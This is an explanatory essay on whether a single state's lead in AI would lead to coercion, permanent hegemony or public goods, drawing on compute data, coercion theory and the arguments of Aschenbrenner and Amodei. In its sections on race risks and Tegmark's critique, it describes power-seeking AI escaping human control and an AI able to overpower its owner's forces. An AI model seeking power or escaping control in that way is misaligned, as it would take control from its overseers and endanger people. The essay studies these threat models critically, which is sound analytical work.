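# AI dominance by a single state: coercion, infrastructure attacks and lasting hegemony, or public benefits

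## What AI dominance means and which states are ahead

AI dominance is a lead in artificial intelligence large enough that other states must consider what the leader will allow. The United States and China are far ahead of all other countries in building AI, and both treat it as a source of national power. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI action plan titled "Winning the AI Race". According to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), the plan assumes that whichever country achieves dominance will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. The essay rejects that premise, arguing that the two countries are on different paths and that there is no single finish line.

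### Three grades of dominance

AI dominance comes in degrees, and the weakest is the power to deny others the best AI. This usually means denying them frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was one in November 2026), or compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Denial of access means withholding models, chips or cloud services from foreigners, whether or not the state demands anything in return. For example, American rules have banned sales to China of the very fast memory that AI chips need since December 2024, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Open-weight models limit this power because anyone can download their parameters and run them, and most leading Chinese firms release their best work this way. A ministry in Nairobi with a copy can keep using it whatever Beijing or Washington decides,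 as long as it has the chips.

A stronger grade of dominance is a clear military or cyber edge, where the leader's forces find targets faster than the enemy can move them, or its software breaks into networks that the other side cannot defend. Späth (2026) reports in *The Great AI Game*, a policy analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, that in February 2026 American planners used the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which ran on Anthropic's Claude and Palantir software, to select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours. In testing, a Maven cell of 20 people matched the speed of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Such an edge counts for less against a nuclear power, which has a second-strike force of nuclear weapons, such as missiles on hidden submarines, that would survive a surprise attack and could be used to retaliate.

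In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the strongest grade of dominance a decisive strategic advantage, a lead sufficient to achieve complete world domination. A state would have one if, say, its AI could find every hostile submarine and disable every launch system before any rival could respond. Accounts of how a state might gain such a lead usually depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, neither of which yet exists in any agreed form. AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, so that one system could replace a leading programmer, lawyer and physicist. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, and it might design weapons that no human engineer could understand. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations,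 writes that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if performance keeps rising predictably with model size, data and compute. Many leaders of AI firms believe that it will, but other researchers are more sceptical.

Much of the disagreement about AI dominance comes from people meaning different degrees of it, so claims that seem to conflict can both be right. A writer who points to Washington's control over advanced chips means the power to refuse others access. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* calls a lead large enough for hegemony unlikely for either the US or China, because it would take a breakthrough that the leader could defend against imitators.

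A state has hegemony when it sets the rules other states live by, without necessarily ruling them, as the United States did for much of the world's trade and finance after 1945. Hegemons have declined before, but lock-in is a distribution of power so stable that nothing inside the system can undo it. A regime whose AI-run police and army needed no human cooperation might be an example, since neither mutiny nor revolt could bring it down.

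### Coercion, and what it requires

Coercion means getting another state to act, or not to act, by threatening harm or the loss of something it needs. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling divided it into deterrence, a threat intended to stop someone from acting, and compellence, a threat intended to make someone act. For example, a state could try to deter a rival from blockading Taiwan by threatening to cut off the rival's firms from the chips they rent abroad. It could also use that threat to try to compel the rival to open its data centres to the threatening state's inspectors by March.

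Schelling argued that compellence is usually harder than deterrence because the target has to act. When a state deters, it draws a line and waits, and the target complies by doing nothing and can claim that it never planned anything else. To compel, a state needs a deadline, since otherwise the target can stall indefinitely, and it often has to start the punishment and keep it up until the target gives way. The target must yield in public, which damages its standing, and it needs some reason to think that yielding will end the matter. A state with dominant AI might find that assurance hard to give, because it could use the same lead to back a second demand.

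Some of what a leading state might do is not coercion. Shutting down an enemy's power grid to win a war is force, since it doesn't need the enemy's consent to succeed. American controls on chip exports serve largely to slow China down, and to that extent they deny China access without asking for anything in return.

A threat to withhold AI also depends on the government's control over the companies that make it. State control of AI firms is a government's power, through ownership, law, contracts or pressure, to decide what they build, release, sell or refuse. Segal describes a case of pressure in which the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, even though Claude was supporting American operations in Iran at the time.

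A leading state may choose to share its gains from AI as public goods, which others can use without paying for them or using them up. If an American model finds a flaw in widely used software and its maker publishes the repair, users everywhere are safer. Other gains leave the country without anyone's permission. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from the leading state to those that follow, by trade, copying, publication or theft. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese AI firms to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, because they train their models on the answers of American ones (called distillation), adopt efficiency gains that American firms have proven, and read the same blog posts.

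### Frontier models

The United States leads in frontier models, though the size of its lead depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capabilities. It found that every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind.

The latest standings show a wide gap between the best US and Chinese models. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta ranked between them. However, Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, and Chinese models did slightly worse on some of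 the tests it added, so part of the gap may come from that change.

Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in October. On LiveBench, a different set of tests, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) put the gap at 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. But DeepSeek still ranked only sixth, which suggests that LiveBench barely separates the leading American models from one another either. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. The wider gap is probably more accurate, though rankings change quickly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

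China looks stronger in its number of models and developers than at the frontier. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones for 2024; its 2026 edition counted 50 and 30, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier firms with a changing group of dozens in China. Outside the United States and China, Späth finds one company with a model in the leading group, France's Mistral AI.

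### Compute and chips

The American lead is much larger in compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate, drawn from customs records, that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The often-quoted figures of 75 and 15 per cent come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers only the supercomputers in its dataset and puts the European Union's share at around 5 per cent. Companies own most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025.

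Counting chips by location understates the computing power available to Chinese firms, because they also rent chips in other countries, especially Malaysia and Singapore. Renting has become harder. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on such rentals, and that Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, had allegedly postponed releases because it lacked chips. Epoch AI calculates that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, so most of the world's compute is recent, and a country that loses access to new chips for two years falls far behind.

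China's own chip industry cannot yet fill the gap. Epoch AI estimated the total computing power of the AI chips that Huawei, China's leading designer, and the American firm Nvidia would each produce in 2026. It expected 1.5 million chips from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia, equivalent to 880,000 and 23 million of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Huawei would thus produce less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power, and no more than 6 per cent even at the favourable end of Epoch's range. Two shortages explain most of the difference. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and it fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as its Taiwanese competitor TSMC. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is even scarcer. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's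 through 2028. Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips into one system, 384 against Nvidia's 72.

The United States does not control the whole chip supply chain either. TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the Dutch company ASML supplies almost all the machines that print the circuits. Those machines contain American components, and Späth explains that Washington uses this dependence to press the Netherlands into refusing export licences for China. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which chipmakers and other electronics makers need. Engineers in Shenzhen have built a copy of ASML's most advanced type of machine, but as of June 2026 it was unclear whether it fully worked.

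Taiwan and the Netherlands therefore hold positions that neither large power can replace soon. Japan has put more than $16 billion of public money into the chipmaker Rapidus, and the United Arab Emirates plans a data-centre campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. Späth still concludes that no state outside the leading pair can secure every layer for itself, so the others can only choose whom to depend on and on what terms.

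### Electricity and use in the economy

China's strongest layer is electricity, of which it generates about twice as much as the United States. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this matters little at present, partly because China has less electricity per head and industry uses almost two-thirds of the supply. The per-head figure seems irrelevant, since data centres draw on the grid as a whole. Her stronger argument is that power cannot replace missing chips. Cheap electricity lets China run inefficient chips at tolerable cost, and it would matter far more if the chip shortage eased.

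The evidence on the use of AI in the economy is thinner, and experts disagree. In the RAND study *AI and Geopolitics*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) expected that China might do better than the United States at building existing AI into its workflows and weapons. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told a congressional committee that Beijing's goal is to put AI to use rather than to develop AGI. Caixin Global also lists China as ahead in robots.

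Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs* summary, a Russian-language digest of an article in that journal, makes the opposite case. American companies use cloud services more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. Small Chinese hospitals that tried to adopt DeepSeek's model found they had no systems to collect the data it needed. These facts show how ready each economy is for AI rather than how widely each uses it. The United States also leads in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But Chinese firms give many of their models away, so revenue is a poor measure of use.

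### Three views of dominance

People who accept most of these figures still disagree about what a larger lead would mean. Some think dominance is dangerous because a state far enough ahead would coerce its rivals, attack the systems they depend on, and make its position permanent. Others think it can do good. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whom Qian quotes and criticises, wants democracies to keep the largest lead they can so that they have room to slow down and develop AI safely. A third group thinks no state can gain or keep the strong kind of dominance, because rivals copy too quickly and no single breakthrough would settle the contest.

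## The case that a dominant state would coerce the rest

Many people who fear AI dominance do not rest their case on the character of any one government. They argue that a large enough lead would give whichever state held it the means and the motive to coerce the others, and that the others could do nothing about it. The argument has five premises:

1. A lead in AI research compounds, so that a small lead grows into one that rivals cannot close.
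2. The leader can convert its lead into means of force or denial.
3. Rivals cannot retaliate, even with nuclear weapons.
4. The leader has reason to use its advantage before its rivals catch up.
5. Nothing that happens afterwards ends its position.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to stating this case in full. It sorts the published views of AI researchers and executives into three groups. Holders of the "dominance doctrine" expect that the first state or firm to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Holders of the "extinction doctrine" expect equally rapid progress but think humans will lose control of the AI. Holders of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without producing weapons that let one side defeat all the rest, so they can accept that the United States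 is ahead and still see little danger of world domination.

### How a lead could compound

The dominance doctrine starts from the prospect that AI systems will do most AI research themselves, so that each generation builds a better one faster. Shortages of chips or electricity might slow this down, but AI could ease them by designing faster chips and speeding up production. Suppose the leader reaches this point six months before its rival, and its AI then does a year's worth of research every month. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has done six more years' worth of research. The rival then speeds up as well and may never be more than six months behind, but six months now makes an enormous difference in capability. For this reason, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of only months could be decisive.

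Expert opinion gives some support to the idea that AI could widen the technological gap between countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that, within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks, technology would be advancing over ten times faster. But the question concerned technology in general, and faster progress everywhere does not by itself widen the gap between two countries.

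*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) concludes that a decisive advantage requires an extremely rapid jump in military capability. If AI improved gradually, it argues, rivals would see the leader pulling away and could copy it, spy on it or attack it in time. The paper assumes a rapid jump for the sake of argument, so it is not evidence that one will happen.

### From a lead to force

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whoever builds superintelligence first could use it to take control of the world. Later writers have been more specific about the means. Amadori and colleagues list new weapons of mass destruction, coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and automated industries whose output grows explosively. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. In the most extreme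 case, the leading state would shut down every other country's AI programme, by threat or by attack, so that no rival could catch up.

In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz objects that much stronger states often fail to subdue weaker opponents. The United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq although it was stronger than its opponents by every measure. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have violently repelled all attempts at contact despite having only Stone Age technology. The island is a poor example, since no state has much to gain by subduing it. The wars are better examples, but in each the United States was trying to decide who would govern another country. A state that wanted only to close a rival's data centres or make it withdraw a fleet would need far less control over the rival's population.

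Nuclear weapons are a larger obstacle. As Katzke and Futerman note, the United States might win an all-out war with China, but it would not risk losing a major city to do so. To dictate to a nuclear power, the leader would have to undermine the threat of retaliation. Its AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such methods, even with superintelligence. A state with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally lacks this protection, so the leader could coerce it without solving this problem.

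### Why the leader might act

According to offensive realism, a theory of international politics, states have a motive to seek hegemony no matter who governs them. Its best-known advocate, John Mearsheimer, starts from anarchy, meaning that no authority above states protects them. In a 2026 article, summarised in India's World's *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, he writes that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete". According to Baripedia's *Structural Realism in the Modern World*, he holds that hegemony is the most reliable way for a state to be secure. On this theory, a state that could gain hegemony through AI would try to do so, even if it were a democracy.

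This motive is hard to reconcile with the premise that a lead compounds, because a state certain that its rivals could never catch up would have no need to hurry. The leader hurries because it cannot be sure that foreign spies have not copied its best model, or that its next breakthrough will come before theirs. Stopping the other programmes would remove that doubt, and Amadori and colleagues describe a state using a decisive advantage in this way.

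Even friendly plans for American dominance include some coercion. Aschenbrenner proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept limits on AI, and in return Washington would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits. He expected them to agree because they would know they had no other option. In Schelling's terms this is compellence, and it runs into the problem of assurance, because once China had given up its programme, it would have little means of holding Washington to the promise.

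### Whether the position could last

A permanent winner would create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order in which one decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its supremacy. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) defends the idea by analogy. When a much smarter and better organised agent enters a domain, it usually reshapes it to suit itself, and the weaker inhabitants cannot undo the result. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang add in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI-driven surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

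History supports this less than it seems to. Conquered peoples have often lost everything, but their conquerors' empires have also ended. A state that dominated AI would be able to stop anyone else from building the technology that might one day defeat it, and no past empire had that kind of control over its rivals' growth.

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) disputes a different assumption, that a power of this size could remain a single, stable agent. A dominant state has ministries, armed services and factions, and they might fight over the AI or use it against one another. In a note on a book about AI and geopolitics edited by Hal Brands, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) describes another disagreement, about whether the lead could last long enough to matter. One contributor, Mark Leonard, expects AI to become a commodity, which would erase the advantage of being first.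 Brands writes that first movers are "eventually overtaken".

### What the same premises imply about a race

Katzke and Futerman argue that these premises make it extremely dangerous for a state to race to superintelligence, even though racing seems the obvious response. If superintelligence would put every other state at the winner's mercy, a rival that knows this has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The racing state also faces a dilemma over secrecy, because rivals that can steal its research will keep pace, while rivals that cannot may have no way to stop it except force.

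A state could escape this danger in three ways, none of them attractive. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the state would not need to beat them. It might hide its progress, but a project of this size would show up in energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be very close and the leader would have no spare time for safety work.

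The leading state could also lose control of its AI. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, which would make the system harder to control because researchers would have little time to test whether methods that worked on weaker systems still worked.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a government might still go ahead. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance that building superintelligence will end in a loss of control that threatens human survival. They also see a 20 per cent chance that, if they hold back, China will build it and either lose control or gain a decisive advantage. Officials who regard subjection to China as no better than extinction will choose to build it, because that carries the lower risk.

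Katzke and Futerman model the race as a game in which each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Each side then prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so inspections that establish this trust could prevent the race. This result depends on giving the lone racer only 2, a low score that Katzke and Futerman justify by the risks of war, loss of control and tyranny at home. A government that thought it could avoid all of these might value winning alone at more than 10, and then it would do better by racing whatever the other side did. Cooperation therefore depends on whether leaders believe these risks are real.

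Rendall and colleagues give a similar list of three risks. The first and plainest is that the United States might lose the race. At most one side can win, so a government that speeds up the race may be hastening its own subjection.

The second risk is war. States can't count AI capability the way they count planes and missiles, so each side may overrate its own strength and expect to win. A race would also encourage states to automate military decisions, perhaps including nuclear launches. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of the launch decision.

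The third risk is that no human government ends up in charge. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent of AI researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. If such a system escaped control, it could become the dominant power. The argument that a dominant state would coerce the rest therefore also assumes that that state controls its own AI. Amadori and colleagues treat this assumption as the main difference between the dominance and extinction doctrines.

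Rendall and colleagues are more cautious about the politics than many writers on either side. They say the effect of superintelligence on world politics is very hard to predict, and they doubt that China is racing towards it. They worry that American talk of a race could start one.

### Power without checks

The remaining danger Katzke and Futerman describe is the concentration of power inside the winning state. Whoever controlled the AI, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over fellow citizens that the state had over foreigners. They draw on a 2024 essay by Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, which applies republican political thought to superintelligence. In this tradition, people stay free because institutions limit power. Katzke and Futerman take from the essay that superintelligence would give too much power for any limits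 to look credible. The best remaining outcome might be "enlightened despotism", in which people live well only because their ruler happens to be kind.

*The Enlightened Absolutists* traces the idea to Polybius, a Greek scholar who studied the Roman Republic. He thought the Republic was stable because the consuls, senate and assemblies could check one another, not simply because Romans were virtuous. On this view, constitutions work by making it risky to abuse power. A ruler with nothing to fear from anyone runs no such risk, and even a decent one is still tempted to abuse power.

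The same reasoning applies between states. Rendall and colleagues cite Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (2019) for the idea that a state with a decisive advantage could take the world from anarchy to hierarchy. Anarchy is dangerous, but a bullied state can still arm, find allies or play one great power against another. Under a hierarchy, it can only ask the leader for better treatment and has nobody else to turn to if the leader refuses.

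Elections in the leading state do not solve the problem of coercion, because foreigners cannot vote in them. Suppose an American president cut off AI services to Brazil to win a trade dispute, and American voters liked the result. American democracy would be working as designed, but Brazilians could not vote out the government coercing them. The argument therefore applies even if the leading state is not a dictatorship. A dictatorship might treat other countries much worse, but a democracy would also have the power to do so.

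### Would a democracy restrain itself?

The main objection to this argument is that a state able to coerce its neighbours may not want to, and Mearsheimer's theory is poorly suited to identifying such cases. Slenzok, in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer’s Offensive Realism*, criticises the broader school for treating each state as a single actor and ignoring what happens inside it. In a democracy, courts, legislatures, newspapers and elections all limit what a leader can do, and Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States could rely on these constitutional safeguards even after it had won.

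The reply is that these institutions work only because governments need people to carry out their orders. *Liberty by Design* describes how automation could remove this restraint. Employees sometimes refuse to do something illegal, and others expose it to the public. Most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under direct orders, which limits a commander's ability to commit atrocities or stage a coup, but a fully automated army would have no soldiers to refuse. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn in *AGI, governments, and free societies* that automating the decisions now left to civil servants' discretion is one way AGI could push a free society towards a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for its citizens to control.

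Taxpayers could lose influence too. Governments have often had to bargain with the people who paid for their wars. If most of a state's income came from a few highly automated companies, it would have less need to bargain with anyone else.

This reply is strongest about repression at home. Soldiers who would not shoot their own countrymen may be willing to bomb foreigners, so their consciences have probably done less to protect other countries than voters' dislike of casualties, conscription and war taxes has. But AI could weaken that restraint too. Aschenbrenner expects a state with superintelligence to destroy a rival's military power without taking significant casualties, and voters have little reason to object to a war that barely affects them.

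Partial automation already reduces the number of people whose cooperation a government needs. The 20-person Maven cell matched the speed of 2,000 people. Everyone in the cell could still refuse an order, but a commander can choose 20 loyal officers far more easily than 2,000.

Human cooperation may be harder to replace than the reply suggests. In the October 2026 issue of the Journal of Democracy, one essay argues that an autocrat with perfect surveillance still needs people to enforce his orders, who can shirk, defect or disobey. Another warns that AI surveillance will let autocrats find and remove officials who leak, delay or refuse to cooperate, unless democracies give those officials new legal protection. Both could be right for a time, because surveillance makes refusal riskier long before robots can enforce orders.

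A democracy might also weaken its own restraints to win. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier of AI but not at centralisation, because an authoritarian system is already built to concentrate power. A democracy that centralised its AI to stay ahead would give up the pluralism that its rival cannot copy without losing control. Democratic restraint would then be least reliable in the country most determined to win.

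### Which premises can be tested

The claim that a lead compounds is the easiest to test. If it is true, the gap in capability between the leader and its followers should widen as AI does more of the research. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch deck which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. That prediction can be checked over the next few years, but so far China's average lag of seven months does not look impossible to close.

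Exercises, cyber trials and real wars can partly test whether a state can turn AI dominance into military force. Tests can also show whether a sensor finds submarines or an interceptor hits missiles, but only a war could show whether a whole nuclear force would fail. Leaders would have to act on estimates, and if they were wrong, their cities could be destroyed.

History can help test the claim about motive by showing how often strong states have used temporary advantages to coerce others. Past cases are only a partial guide because earlier leaders needed large numbers of soldiers and officials. The claim that nothing could end the leader's position is the hardest to test, because only a successful challenge could settle it, no matter how much time passes.

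The conclusion that one state would rule permanently depends on all five premises. If the first has a 70 per cent chance of being true, and each of the others has a 70 per cent chance given those before it, the chance that all five are true is about 17 per cent. Ordinary coercion requires much less. Mateusz describes an advantage that falls short of world domination but strengthens a state's position in negotiations. Such a state could threaten to cut off a country that depended on its AI, even if its lead was shrinking and its nuclear rivals were perfectly safe.

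## The case that a dominant state would do good

People who welcome AI dominance often agree with those who fear it that some state will get far ahead. They argue that a democracy would use the lead better than a dictatorship, that a lead would give it time to make AI safe, that the world needs one strong state to pay for order, and that a single supreme power could stop arms races. Someone can accept any one of these arguments without the others, but each depends on the leading state keeping its word once nobody can force it to.

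### Better a democracy than a dictatorship

Aschenbrenner made this argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He compared the military advantage from superintelligence to the one American-led forces had in the 1991 Gulf War, when a technological lead of perhaps 20 or 30 years helped them rout a large Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. He thought China could still win the race. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he feared that a Chinese victory might produce a stable worldwide totalitarian regime. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes him saying in an interview that the stakes included "whether liberal democracy survives".

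Aschenbrenner wrote that he believed in democracy because he did not know what the right values were. The argument therefore does not depend on Americans being wiser or kinder than other people. A dictator with superintelligence could impose one plan on everybody, mistakes included, and use AI systems under his control to find anyone who objected. In a free country, people would go on arguing, and voters could remove a government that had used the technology badly. Anthropic similarly wants democracies to lead because governments that answer to their people face checks on their use of powerful technology.

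In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei turned this preference into a plan called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for help promoting democracy. As the coalition grew, its adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same bargain. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that supplied civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised to use it peacefully.

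Amodei has since put more weight on the danger from democracies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) ranked democracies with advanced AI as the second most serious threat of AI-enabled tyranny, after the Chinese Communist Party. He too fears that automation would let a government turn its army and spies on its own citizens. He now regards domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate, and suggests that courts or legislatures might help oversee autonomous weapons. His general rule is that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

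Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* made these limits conditions of joining the coalition. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. In return they would share chips and chipmaking equipment, defend one another with AI, and align their rules so that, for example, new drugs reached patients sooner. The 2024 plan asked countries to support the promotion of democracy, while the new one would admit states that are "less naturally aligned" if they met the coalition's standards, and would leave each member full authority over its own affairs. Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join. He also wants the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear, which puts pressure on countries that would rather not choose. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* compares the proposal to Cold War blocs.

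Some Americans who want their country to dominate AI oppose denying others access to it. American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* argues that the United States will stay ahead by getting governments and firms everywhere to adopt American chips, cloud services and models, and that export controls on general-purpose AI technology may no longer be useful. It also warns that countries that fall behind will depend on foreign technology and be vulnerable to coercion, though this would be equally true of a country that bought everything from the United States.

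A critic of the entente, writing in Current Affairs, objects that Amodei would be strengthening the military of an American government that had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another. This is a gap in the argument from democracy. Democracies may on average be safer with power than dictatorships, but a decisive lead would go to whichever administration was in office at the time, and the next election might come too late to matter.

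### A lead as time for safety

Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, wants the United States to build a lead over China in AI and then use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. If two developers are level, whichever stops to test its models falls behind, so neither stops. A developer that is a year ahead can stop for months and still be first. Aschenbrenner made the same point in 2024, writing that a lead of one or two years would leave room for safety work and a lead of one or two months would leave almost none.

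At present, the American lead would allow only a short pause. Chinese models are about seven months behind, so American developers could stop for up to that long before China caught up. The pause could be longer if Chinese firms slowed down too, which is plausible because they learn so much from American models. But Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so if it stopped alone, another American firm would overtake it long before a Chinese one did. The national lead allows a pause only if all the leading American firms slow down together, which would take a law, an agreement or strong government pressure.

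Buchanan's plan also has to account for the risk of pursuing the lead. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente is against America's own security interests, regardless of its ethics. He believes researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so a race would probably end with AI out of human control. He proposes that each country stop its own companies from building AGI until they can show they can control it. He expects the Chinese government to understand the reason for this, since an AI that escaped control would also threaten its hold on power.

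Racing for a lead may also make the rival more dangerous. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AI as a matter of national survival helps create the threat it describes, because it justifies extraordinary and often military measures. The essay draws on Nathan Sears (2023), who argued that twentieth-century governments failed to eliminate threats to all humanity because they treated them as problems of national defence.

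Buchanan's argument is therefore stronger as advice about how to use a lead than as a reason to race for a bigger one. A government with a seven-month lead can use three of those months for testing, while one that wants a two-year lead first has to speed up, and may never decide that its lead is large enough to start using.

### Order as a public good

The idea that the world needs a dominant state predates the debate about AI. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of 1929 was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. In his view, some country had to keep a market open for goods that nobody else would buy, lend abroad when other lenders stopped, and supply cash in a banking panic, and only one country could do this at a time. Political scientists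 later developed his account into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that open trade and international order are public goods that only a dominant state will reliably supply.

Suppose a worldwide system for finding and repairing software flaws costs $10 billion a year and prevents $40 billion of damage. A state that would otherwise suffer 40 per cent of the damage saves $16 billion, so it will pay for the whole system even if nobody helps. If the damage falls equally on ten states, each saves only $4 billion and none will pay alone. They could share the cost, but each would prefer to let the other nine pay.

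A state that dominated AI might supply several public goods, such as software repairs, published safety research and early warning of new diseases. But much of what supporters of American dominance propose to share consists of club goods, which only members enjoy. A supplier can cut off anyone who uses a model through the cloud, and every query takes up chips that someone else could have used.

Coalition members cannot count on the benefits either. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) records that on 12 June, the day after Amodei published his essay on the coalition, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company can share its models abroad only while its government allows it.

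Duncan Snidal pointed out in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that a state strong enough to supply order by itself is usually strong enough to make others pay for it. It then behaves like a government that collects taxes, and weaker states gain only if the order is worth more to them than the tax. In the example above, the other states save $24 billion between them. If the dominant state makes them pay $30 billion, they end up $6 billion worse off than with no system, while it gains $36 billion. They will still pay if refusing would leave them even worse off.

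Snidal also argued that a small group of states can supply a public good without a hegemon. If the software system saves two states $8 billion each, they could split its $10 billion cost and each come out $3 billion ahead. This works when the group is small enough for each member to see that the system would collapse without its contribution. The United States and China might form such a group for some AI risks, since each has a lot to lose.

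Robert Keohane made a different case against the need for a hegemon in *After Hegemony* (1984). He accepted that American power had helped create the trade and financial institutions set up after 1945, but argued that states had good reasons to keep them as that power declined. Such institutions are easier to maintain than to create, and they let governments see what others are doing, make cheating easier to detect, and save governments from negotiating every agreement from the beginning.

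Keohane's argument is still compatible with a dominant state helping to found institutions. AI has few international institutions with any power to inspect or punish, so there is less to maintain than there was in trade. A state with a temporary lead could help set up such institutions, and other states could then maintain them after it lost that lead. This case for dominance is much more modest than Kindleberger's, because it does not require any state to stay dominant.

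### One power to end arms races

Bostrom's argument for a singleton, a single authority at the top, starts from problems that separate states cannot solve even when they all want to. Two states may both prefer a world without a new weapon, yet each builds it because neither can be sure the other will not. A singleton would have no rival to fear and could stop anyone else from starting to build one.

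Bostrom took this further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn and cannot put back. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but humanity may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons would have been one if people could have made them at home from common materials. With many independent states and billions of people, somebody would have used them. Bostrom concluded that a civilisation facing such a technology would need very effective policing inside each state and some way to enforce rules on all states.

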